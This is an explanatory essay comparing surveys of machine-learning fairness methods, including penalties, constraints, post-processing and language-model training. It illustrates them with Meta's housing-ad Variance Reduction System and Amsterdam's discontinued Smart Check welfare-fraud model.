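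| Individuals | Limit | Unknown | The similarity rule, if the distance ignores groups |
| Subgroups | Penalty | Known | MIFair |
| Subgroups | Penalty | Unknown | No clear example |
| Subgroups | Limit | Unknown | DRO, if it counts as a limit |

FairRF, by Zhao and colleagues, fills the most conspicuous gap. The developer names features that are probably related to the missing attribute, such as age, relationship and marital status when the income data lack sex. Simply deleting these features would lower accuracy, so FairRF keeps them and penalizes their correlation with the predictions. According to Kenfack and colleagues, training minimizes

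L + η Σⱼ λⱼR(xⱼ, ŷ) + β Σⱼ λⱼ²,

where R measures the correlation between feature xⱼ and the prediction ŷ. The weights λⱼ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Training alternates between adjusting the model and adjusting these weights.

Learning the weights does not reveal which features best indicate a person's sex. The formula gives the lowest weight to the feature most correlated with the predictions. For example, if the correlations of three features with the predictions are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, η is 1 and β is 0.5, the weights that minimize the objective are 0.23, 0.33 and 0.43. A larger β makes the weights more equal. Without any record of sex, the method cannot identify the best stand-in, so it depends on the developer having chosen the right features.

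The blank for penalties with an unknown attribute was misleading even in 2021, because *Fairness in Deep Learning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2019) had already described penalties on a model's explanations. Annotators mark which parts of an input are related to a protected trait. In the sentence "The conversation with Malik was heartbreaking", for example, they mark only the name, which suggests the person's race. Training then penalizes the model if an explanation method shows that the marked word influenced the prediction. This requires labels for words, but no record of anyone's race. Wan and colleagues mention such penalties only in their discussion of open research problems.

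For individual fairness, Wang and colleagues list two methods that need no group labels, FDCPH and fairIndvCox. Both are for survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as a death or a loan default. FDCPH builds into training the rule that similar people should get similar predictions. The developer has to choose how much predictions may differ for a given difference in inputs, which is hard because the two are on different scales. FairIndvCox avoids this choice by comparing rankings. The patient most similar to another in the input data should also have one of the most similar predictions.

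Such a method uses either a penalty or a limit, depending on how it treats violations. Suppose two applicants are at distance 0.1 and have approval probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. The probabilities differ by 0.3, which is 0.2 more than permitted. A penalty adds η × 0.2 to the loss and may leave the violation in place, whereas a limit excludes the model. Wang and colleagues warn that either way the rule can restrict predictions more for some groups than for others. GEIF, a method for data about networks of people, corrects for this but needs the group labels.

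No method clearly combines subgroups, a penalty and an unknown attribute. FairRF does not, because it penalizes correlation with each related feature separately. If one feature stood in for race and another for sex, a classifier could approve only Black men and white women while its decisions were uncorrelated with either feature. A developer could instead penalize dependence on all the related features jointly, for example with the distance covariance of Lee and colleagues. Neither Kenfack and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues list a clear example of such a method.

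Some later methods fall between "known" and "unknown". APOD starts with a few people whose group is recorded and penalizes gaps between the groups in that sample. It then selects the next person for an annotator to label, choosing someone from the predicted group with the most errors who is unlike the people already labeled. The developer retrains the model and repeats the process, so the sensitive attribute is known for more people as training goes on.

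### Surveys that sort by stage or technique

Du and colleagues sort methods by the kind of unfairness and the stage at which the developer intervenes. They distinguish unequal outcomes, such as a hiring tool that favors men, from unequal accuracy, such as face recognition that works poorly for darker-skinned women. They divide unequal outcomes by whether the developer can trace the problem to particular input features or has to look for it in the network's internal representation.

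For methods applied during training, they use "explicit" and "implicit" differently from the 2021 survey by Wan and colleagues. Their example of implicit regularization is the penalty on explanations, which would be explicit under the survey's definition because it is part of the loss. Their explicit regularization includes both the prejudice remover, which is a penalty, and the reductions approach, which uses constraints.

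Grouping penalties and hard constraints together as "explicit regularization" makes experimental results easy to overgeneralize. On the Adult data, Du and colleagues found that the prejudice remover, which uses a penalty, raised the ratio of women's to men's positive rates from 0.35 to 0.96, while accuracy fell from 83.6% to 81.7%. They did not test the reductions approach, which uses constraints, so their results are not evidence about that half of the category.

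Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, also treat penalties and constraints as one type of method because their objectives are similar. But they list different difficulties for each. The effect of a penalty's weight varies between fairness measures and datasets, while conflicting constraints can make training unstable. They put adversarial learning and reweighing in separate categories and acknowledge that reweighing can happen before or during training. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* adapts their scheme and one from another survey into 13 categories.

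The benchmark by Han and colleagues divides the penalties into three categories. Gap regularization compares groups' average scores, either among everyone or among people with the same true outcome. Independence methods, such as the prejudice remover and HSIC, measure how strongly predictions depend on the attribute. Adversarial methods are the third category. Han and colleagues describe independence methods as adding a constraint, but they ran them with fixed weights, which makes them penalties under the 2021 survey's definitions. The division is useful because HSIC had a better overall trade-off than gap regularization, and the 2021 table would put both in the same cell.

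In *Mitigating Unfairness in Machine Learning*, Criscuolo, Dolci and Salnitri list twelve ready-made techniques with the inputs and outputs of each. The three that work during training are adversarial debiasing, the prejudice remover and the reductions approach. All three take the data, the protected attribute and the true outcomes, and return a classifier. Developers can learn from the catalog what they need to run a method, but not whether it will keep unfairness within a set limit. All twelve techniques require the protected attribute, so a lender without it can't use any of them.

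### Surveys that start from the missing data

Kenfack and colleagues replace the single category "unknown" with four constraints on sensitive attributes:

- **Missing:** nobody recorded the attribute, or the law prevents its use.
- **Noisy:** the records contain errors.
- **Private:** the developer can use the attribute only through a technique that protects it, such as multi-party computation.
- **Proxy:** the developer has related features, or records for some people or from another dataset.

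They define these categories by the technical problem, whatever the reason for it. The same lender could therefore fall under "missing" if it trains for the worst-off, "proxy" if it estimates race from surnames and addresses, and "private" if it works with a third party that has the records. The proxy category is broad enough to include both FairRF, which uses no data on anyone's sex, and methods that learn from thousands of people whose sex is on record. Kenfack and colleagues also classify the proxy groups of Gupta and colleagues as post-processing, which matches the experiments, but the 2021 table lists them as constrained training.

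Wang and colleagues' survey divides methods into six types: Rawlsian fairness, adversarial learning, proxies, third parties, individual fairness and unawareness. Some of these types describe a goal, some a technique and some who has the data, so a method can fit more than one. ARL, for example, uses an adversary to pursue a Rawlsian goal. The survey puts it under adversarial learning, along with FairGNN, although the two methods use their adversaries differently. ARL's adversary gives some people's errors more weight, while FairGNN's is trained to predict people's sensitive attributes from the model's internal representation.

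Wang and colleagues also record whether each method can work when the sensitive attribute is completely missing. They wrongly list group DRO as such a method. Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst-off known group, so it needs the groups in advance, as Kenfack and colleagues say. The version that works without group labels is by Hashimoto and colleagues.

| | Fairness goal | Penalties and limits | Sensitive attribute |
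|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Groups, individuals or hybrid | Separate | Known, unknown or irrelevant |
| Du and colleagues | Unequal outcomes or unequal accuracy | Together | Not used for sorting |
| Caton and Haas | Not used for sorting methods | Together | Not used for sorting |
| Han and colleagues | Groups only | Penalties only | Always known |
| Criscuolo and colleagues | Not used for sorting | Together | Always required |
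| Kenfack and colleagues | Worst-off groups or gaps between groups | Together | Missing, noisy, private or proxy |
| Wang and colleagues | Mixed with techniques | Together | Completely or partially missing |

Of these classifications, only the 2021 table separates penalties from hard constraints. Despite its misplaced entries, the table is useful to a lender that must keep its parity gap below 0.05. Kenfack and colleagues' classification is more useful to a lender with no record of its applicants' sex, because that lender must first decide whether it can estimate the attribute, borrow it or do without it.

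### Language models

All three questions are harder to answer for language models. A program can count a lending model's approvals, but a language model writes open-ended text, and its developers seldom know the sex or race of its users. The language methods given as examples in the 2021 survey are mostly implicit. One of them rewrites each sentence to refer to a different group while keeping its meaning, then trains the model to represent the two versions similarly.

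To set a fairness goal for generated text, a developer has to turn the text into numbers. Suppose a lender uses a language model to summarize applications, and a second model rates how favorable each summary is, from 0 to 1. The lender can then compare the average ratings for women and men. But if the rating model scores summaries with feminine pronouns 0.1 too low, the ratings of equally favorable summaries will differ by 0.1, and training the language model to close that gap will make its summaries of women's applications more favorable than those of men's.

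In research on language models, the "known" sensitive attribute may belong to someone mentioned in the prompt, to the user, or to the people whose judgments the developer used for training. This research includes methods of each kind.

In 2020 Po-Sen Huang and colleagues at DeepMind used a penalty to reduce differences in sentiment between a language model's continuations of paired prompts, which differed only in a country, occupation or name. One version of the penalty makes the model's internal representations of the two prompts more similar. This version is explicit because it is a weighted term in the loss, but it also fits the 2021 survey's definition of implicit mitigation because it acts on the representation. The developer creates the pairs by swapping words, so the method needs no data about users, but it cannot detect unfairness toward users whose group is apparent only from how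 they write.

Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University published in 2023, trains one model on human judgments of how helpful an answer is and another on judgments of how harmful it is. It then trains the language model to maximize average helpfulness, using a multiplier to keep average harm within a limit. This would count as constrained optimization in the 2021 table, but the limit does not compare groups. Suppose the limit on average harm is 0. If 90% of the prompts concern a majority group, with an average harm score of −0.2, and 10% concern a minority, with an average of 0.9, the overall average is −0.09, which meets the limit even though the answers about the minority are harmful on average.

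A separate limit for each group, with its own multiplier, would prevent this. It would be a form of bounded group loss, which Agarwal and colleagues proposed for regression. The developer would then need to know which group each prompt concerns. This is easier when the prompt mentions the group than when the relevant group is the one the user belongs to.

In 2024, Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and colleagues used a max-min approach to train a language model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. The data record which group each preference came from, and the groups with the highest losses get more weight as training continues. In a simple version of such a rule, each group's weight is multiplied by exp(loss) at each step. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.5 and 0.9, their shares after one step are about 40% and 60%. In tests on opinion data from different countries,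 the method improved results for the worst-served groups and reduced the imbalance between groups.

The 2021 table lists DRO and ARL, its methods for the worst-off group, under "unknown". Its one max-min method with a known attribute ranks people or items, and helps the worst-off individual while limiting unfairness between groups. The method of Ramesh and colleagues differs from both kinds because it helps the worst-off of several known groups. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues published a max-min method for training language models when the groups are unknown, in the same year as Ramesh and colleagues' method. It infers clusters of people from their preferences, then trains for the cluster the model serves worst. In these two methods, the groups consist of the people who supplied the preferences. If few older people took part, for example, neither method can measure how well the model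 serves older users.

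## What the categories leave out when a system is built

The 2021 table covers only methods that change training. A lender can also train for accuracy alone and then set a separate approval threshold for each group. Hardt and colleagues proposed a version of this for equalized odds in 2016, and hundreds of later papers reported improvements on it. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested those claims and found the old method at least as good as every competing method they could run. (Moritz Hardt also co-wrote the 2016 paper.)

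### Thresholds chosen after training

The method needs only the scores from a finished model and each person's group. Suppose that, of the two highest-scoring women the lending model rejected, one is qualified and one is not. If the lender lowers the women's threshold just enough to approve both, the women's true positive rate rises from 0.50 to 0.67 and their false positive rate from 0.25 to 0.50. The men's rates stay at 0.86 and 0.33. Cruz and Hardt measure unfairness by the larger of the two gaps between men's and women's rates, which falls here from 0.36 to 0.19, while the model's total number of mistakes stays at six.

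Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons made post-processing look worse than it is. Researchers usually required exact equality between groups from it, while the competing methods left some gap. In the Compas test by Zafar and colleagues, for example, post-processing was less accurate than the covariance constraints but left a much smaller gap in false negative rates. That test cannot show which method is more accurate at the same gap. Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the most accurate thresholds for any permitted gap.

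Earlier comparisons also confused the effect of the fairness method with the quality of the underlying model. Cruz and Hardt separate the two by "unprocessing", which takes a model trained for fairness and gives each group the score threshold that maximizes accuracy, ignoring fairness. Suppose an ordinary model has an accuracy of 0.82 and a gap between groups of 0.20, while a fairness-trained model has 0.78 and 0.05. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the fairness-trained model's accuracy only to 0.80, the ordinary model has the better underlying scores. Post-processing the ordinary model to a gap of 0.05 should then give an accuracy of at least about 0.78.

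Cruz and Hardt tested 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, including the reductions approach of Agarwal and colleagues. They trained 50 versions of each, or 1,000 models, in each of 11 test settings on six datasets. The main tests used five prediction tasks from US census surveys, with four racial groups. In each task they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, without regard to fairness, and post-processed it to every level of unfairness. On test data, the post-processed model matched or beat all 1,000 models at every level, within the margin of error. Post-processing also took less computing time, since the randomized reductions approach took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it builds on.

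In three of the five census tasks, a fairness method produced the most accurate underlying model. In two of these, the method was a tool that removes correlations from the data, and in the third it was the grid-search version of the reductions approach. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such methods may gain accuracy partly from the extra computing time they use. The best thresholds for these models' scores were still the ones chosen after training.

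An earlier proof by Hardt and colleagues helps explain the result. If a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions, post-processing them is close to the best way to reach equalized odds. Standard methods such as boosted decision trees probably produce such scores on tables of personal data. This may not hold for images and text, which Cruz and Hardt did not test. In the face-image tests of Troxell and colleagues, correcting scores during training was more accurate than correcting them afterwards, although those tests limited the gap in average scores rather than in error rates.

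The main restriction, as with all separate thresholds, is that the lender must know every new applicant's group and be allowed to act on it. A lender that cannot meet both conditions can use the finding to see what accuracy it could have had with the attribute, but not to choose a training method.

Later papers have not settled whether it is better to enforce fairness during training or afterwards. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) splits training-time methods into two steps, first training a model for performance alone and then adjusting its predictions to meet the fairness requirement. The results matched those of the original methods almost exactly. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) tested training for fairness until the gap fell below a set level and then post-processing. On two tabular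 datasets, this combination generally performed between the two methods used alone. But *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats the older view that training-time methods typically give the best trade-off, and recommends post-processing mainly for systems already in use. Cruz and Hardt's experiments are evidence against that ranking for equalized odds on tabular data.

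### Meta's limits on housing advertisements

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over how Facebook chose which users saw housing ads. It alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on traits protected by the Fair Housing Act, according to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*. A court approved a settlement six days later. Meta agreed to stop using one of its targeting tools for housing ads and to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which changes who sees an ad.

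VRS compares an ad's eligible audience, the users it could reach, with its actual audience, the users who see it. The "variance" between them is the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. For categories such as sex, this is the smallest share of views that would have to move to another group for the two audiences to match. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 42% of the views, the variance is 8%.

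Meta and the Justice Department agreed in January 2023 on the share of ads that must stay within a variance of 10% and the share that must stay within 5%. The outside reviewer, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the department accepted, published its results for May to August 2024 in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024):

| | Ads with 300 or more views: required | Achieved | Ads with more than 1,000 views: required | Achieved |
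|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every limit, and Guidehouse had also verified compliance for September to December 2023. The limits cap the share of ads that are too unbalanced, not the imbalance of each ad, so they do not fit either training scheme in the 2021 table. Of the ads with at least 300 views, 16.2% exceeded a racial variance of 10%, and the settlement allowed up to 19.9%. It did not limit how far those ads could exceed 10%, and it did not count ads with fewer than 300 views.

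The measure also leaves out how many people see an ad. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) objects that Meta can satisfy it by "leveling down". Suppose the eligible audience is half women, and women see an ad 420 times and men 580 times. Meta could bring the variance to zero by showing the ad to men 160 fewer times, without showing it to women any more often.

Meta does not keep records of its users' race, so the results for race depend on estimates made from surnames and addresses, with a probability threshold of 50%. When Guidehouse tried other thresholds on artificial data, the share of ads within the limits changed. Guidehouse accepted 50% because regulators and researchers commonly use it, but common use does not show that the measured variance is close to the true variance.

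Meta also adds random noise to the counts for each racial group to protect privacy, and replaces any negative count with zero. This can make ads with few views look more balanced. It measures the eligible audience from samples that should normally contain at least 4,500 users, which gives a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points on a group's share. Some samples had 385 users or fewer, which raises the margin of error to at least 5 points, as large as the stricter limit. Guidehouse calculated how much the small samples and missing data could have inflated Meta's results and found that the results were above the limits by more than that amount.

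Guidehouse's own calculation matched Meta's figures exactly, but it started from totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse tested the steps that produce those totals on artificial data because the individual records were not available. The review is therefore good evidence that Meta calculated the agreed measure correctly, but it did not cover whether the measure captures discrimination in housing ads.

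The settlement required VRS only for housing. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced plans to extend it later that year, and ProPublica reported that a Meta vice president had said it would also apply to ads for jobs and credit. According to the Justice Department, court oversight was to last through June 27, 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system and its limits since then.

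### Amsterdam's welfare check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyzed the model with the city's cooperation. The model used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. It flagged any application with a risk score above 0.56.

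A wrong flag can lead to requests for bank statements, a summons or a home visit. The city therefore chose to equalize the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. The first model produced these figures:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
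| Wrongly flagged, among the flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. The last row shows a disparity in the opposite direction, with mistakes making up a larger share of the flags for Dutch applicants.

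The city responded by reweighting the training cases, which is a pre-processing method. Suppose the data contain 50 Western applicants, 20 of them labeled worth investigating, and 50 non-Western applicants, 30 of them with that label. If the label were unrelated to nationality, each group would have 25 applicants with it. A common formula gives the 20 Western cases a weight of 25/20 = 1.25 and the 30 non-Western cases a weight of 25/30, or about 0.83, and does the reverse for cases labeled not worth investigating. The city raised and lowered the weights of the same kinds of cases.

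On test applications, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrong flags. The city then ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in a 2023 pilot, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The table combines findings from Lighthouse Reports and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

| | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
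|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, without the model | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The pilot also failed at its main purpose. The city wanted fewer investigations and more of them justified. Internal tests had suggested that the model would be 20% more accurate than caseworkers, but in the pilot it flagged more applications than they had and was no better at finding those worth investigating.

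In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He later told the city council that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been "very difficult to justify". Members of the project team had wanted about one more year to improve it. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

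### Who chooses the measure, the groups and the limit

Amsterdam's officials chose a measure that none of the standard training methods targets by default. The figures above imply that investigators considered about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data worth investigating. If the city had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of all applicants in each group, those flagged would have come from the remaining 53% and 40%. Wrongly flagged applicants would then have made up 28% of the remaining Dutch applicants and 37% of the remaining non-Dutch applicants. The city's measure allows this difference, which equalized odds would rule out.

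After the reweighting, the gap between groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew. Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed. The theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues show that certain measures cannot all be equal across groups, but a better model could still narrow several gaps at once.

The city also had to choose which groups to protect. It corrected only for nationality, and Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting increased the gap between parents and other applicants. The city said it had not checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unfairness toward migrant women. Kearns and colleagues studied this subgroup problem, but a developer can search only for subgroups defined by recorded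 attributes.

The people affected had limited influence over these choices. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and use fewer features. It then called for an end to the experiment, but the city went ahead. Elected council members heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. Meta negotiated the limits on its system with the Justice Department.

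At LinkedIn, the choice starts with what teams may measure. Osoba and colleagues describe rules that require legal approval, set a minimum population size and forbid some measurements. They also rejected a method of correcting for the fact that members who had stated their race were unrepresentative. The method got the direction of the gaps right but did not reliably estimate their size, which the company needed to decide what to fix. A training method that limits a gap to 0.05 assumes that the size of the gap can already be measured reliably.

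### Whether the recorded outcome is right

Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, labeled with what investigators had concluded. The city admitted that this labeling was open to subjective interpretation. If investigators were too quick to judge non-Dutch applicants worth investigating, the model would learn the same bias, and the fairness test would miss part of the harm.

Suppose that of every 100 non-Dutch applicants whom the records show the first model flagged correctly, 5 had done nothing wrong. The share of wrong flags among all non-Dutch applicants would then be about 19.4% instead of 17.7%. Training with a penalty or limit on the recorded figure would not correct this difference. Reweighting also uses the recorded labels, so it depends on the same judgments.

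Meta's measure avoids this problem because, like demographic parity, it compares only who receives something and does not use outcomes. But its result depends on the choice of comparison group. If an advertiser's targeting already leaves out most of one racial group, the people who see an ad can match the racial makeup of its eligible audience perfectly and still include few people from that group.

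### Whether fairness survives new applicants

More than half of Smart Check's training cases were labeled "worth investigating", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients. A model trained on such data predicts far too many problem cases, so a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction, and Lighthouse Reports could not identify the cause.

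The change may be partly due to chance. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men, a relative difference of 22%. A difference at least that large would arise almost one time in five even if the model treated both sexes equally. The change may also reflect differences in the applicants or in how staff judged the flags. The evidence is also incomplete, because the city ran the tests for Lighthouse Reports on data it could not share and did not fully reproduce its earlier results.

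Published tests of fairness methods seldom involve a change in the population. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, examined 33 methods and found that 32 had been tried on the Adult data, which come from a 1994 census. Splitting one old dataset into training and test parts shows how a method handles new people from the same population, but not what happens when the population changes. Even a limit with a statistical guarantee, like that of Thomas and colleagues, assumes that the population stays the same.

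Repeated measurement is a more direct safeguard. Meta had to report its results for each four-month period, so an increase in variance would have appeared in the next report. Amsterdam's pilot served the same purpose on a smaller scale. Without it, the city would have known only that the reweighted model was fair on earlier applications.

### What staff do with the score

Smart Check flagged an application for human review rather than rejecting it. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one enforcement employee was supposed to check whether the flagged application was worth investigating. If it was, a second employee would investigate, and a third, from another department, would make the final decision. Staff could also send investigators applications that the model had not flagged.

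Each of these steps can add or remove bias. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10% of women and 10% of men, but the first employee dismisses half of the wrong flags for men and only a fifth of those for women. Investigators would then wrongly examine 5% of the men and 8% of the women, even though the model satisfies the city's measure exactly.

Employees may also trust the model too much, a problem known as automation bias. If they accept a wrong flag, it goes into the records as a success, which makes the model look more accurate and hides any bias in the flags they accept. Amsterdam wrote work instructions and trained staff to prevent this. The effect of those measures is hard to judge because accounts of the pilot conflict. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications in parallel, while Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old screening, which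 left the city with nothing to compare it with.

The Algorithm Register marks Smart Check as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists advantages that include more equal treatment and better selection than by staff. The pilot did not support either claim.

### Whether to use a model at all

Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to the risk of bias, and also argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. No fairness term can resolve the second objection, since a model that wrongly flags 15% of every group satisfies the city's measure, as does a model that flags nobody.

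Fairness researcher Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that preventing discrimination requires dealing with its deeper causes instead of adding an optimization step afterwards. Weerts also suggests that preventing fraud might be better than detecting it. De Zwart proposed building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied.

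Stopping a system has drawbacks too. When Amsterdam ended Smart Check, it returned to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that this decision also had bias built into it. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had not systematically tried to correct. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

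This argument supports comparing a model with the process it would replace. It does not show that Smart Check should have continued, since the pilot found no gain in accuracy and the model more often wrongly flagged the same groups that caseworkers had. The better case for continuing was that the team might have improved the model within a year, while nobody was working on the caseworkers' bias.

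### What surveys of methods can still offer

Waller and colleagues acknowledge that fairness depends on the context in which a system operates, but their survey has the narrower aim of recording the limitations of each training method so that researchers can develop better ones. They warn that the methods cannot be compared directly, because researchers tested them with different models, data and measures.

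A good classification could also have helped Amsterdam. The city wanted to equalize the share of people wrongly flagged in each group, but reweighting makes the label independent of nationality in the training data. Because that share is a sum over individuals, the reductions approach could have limited the gap between groups directly, though only in the training data and not among later applicants.
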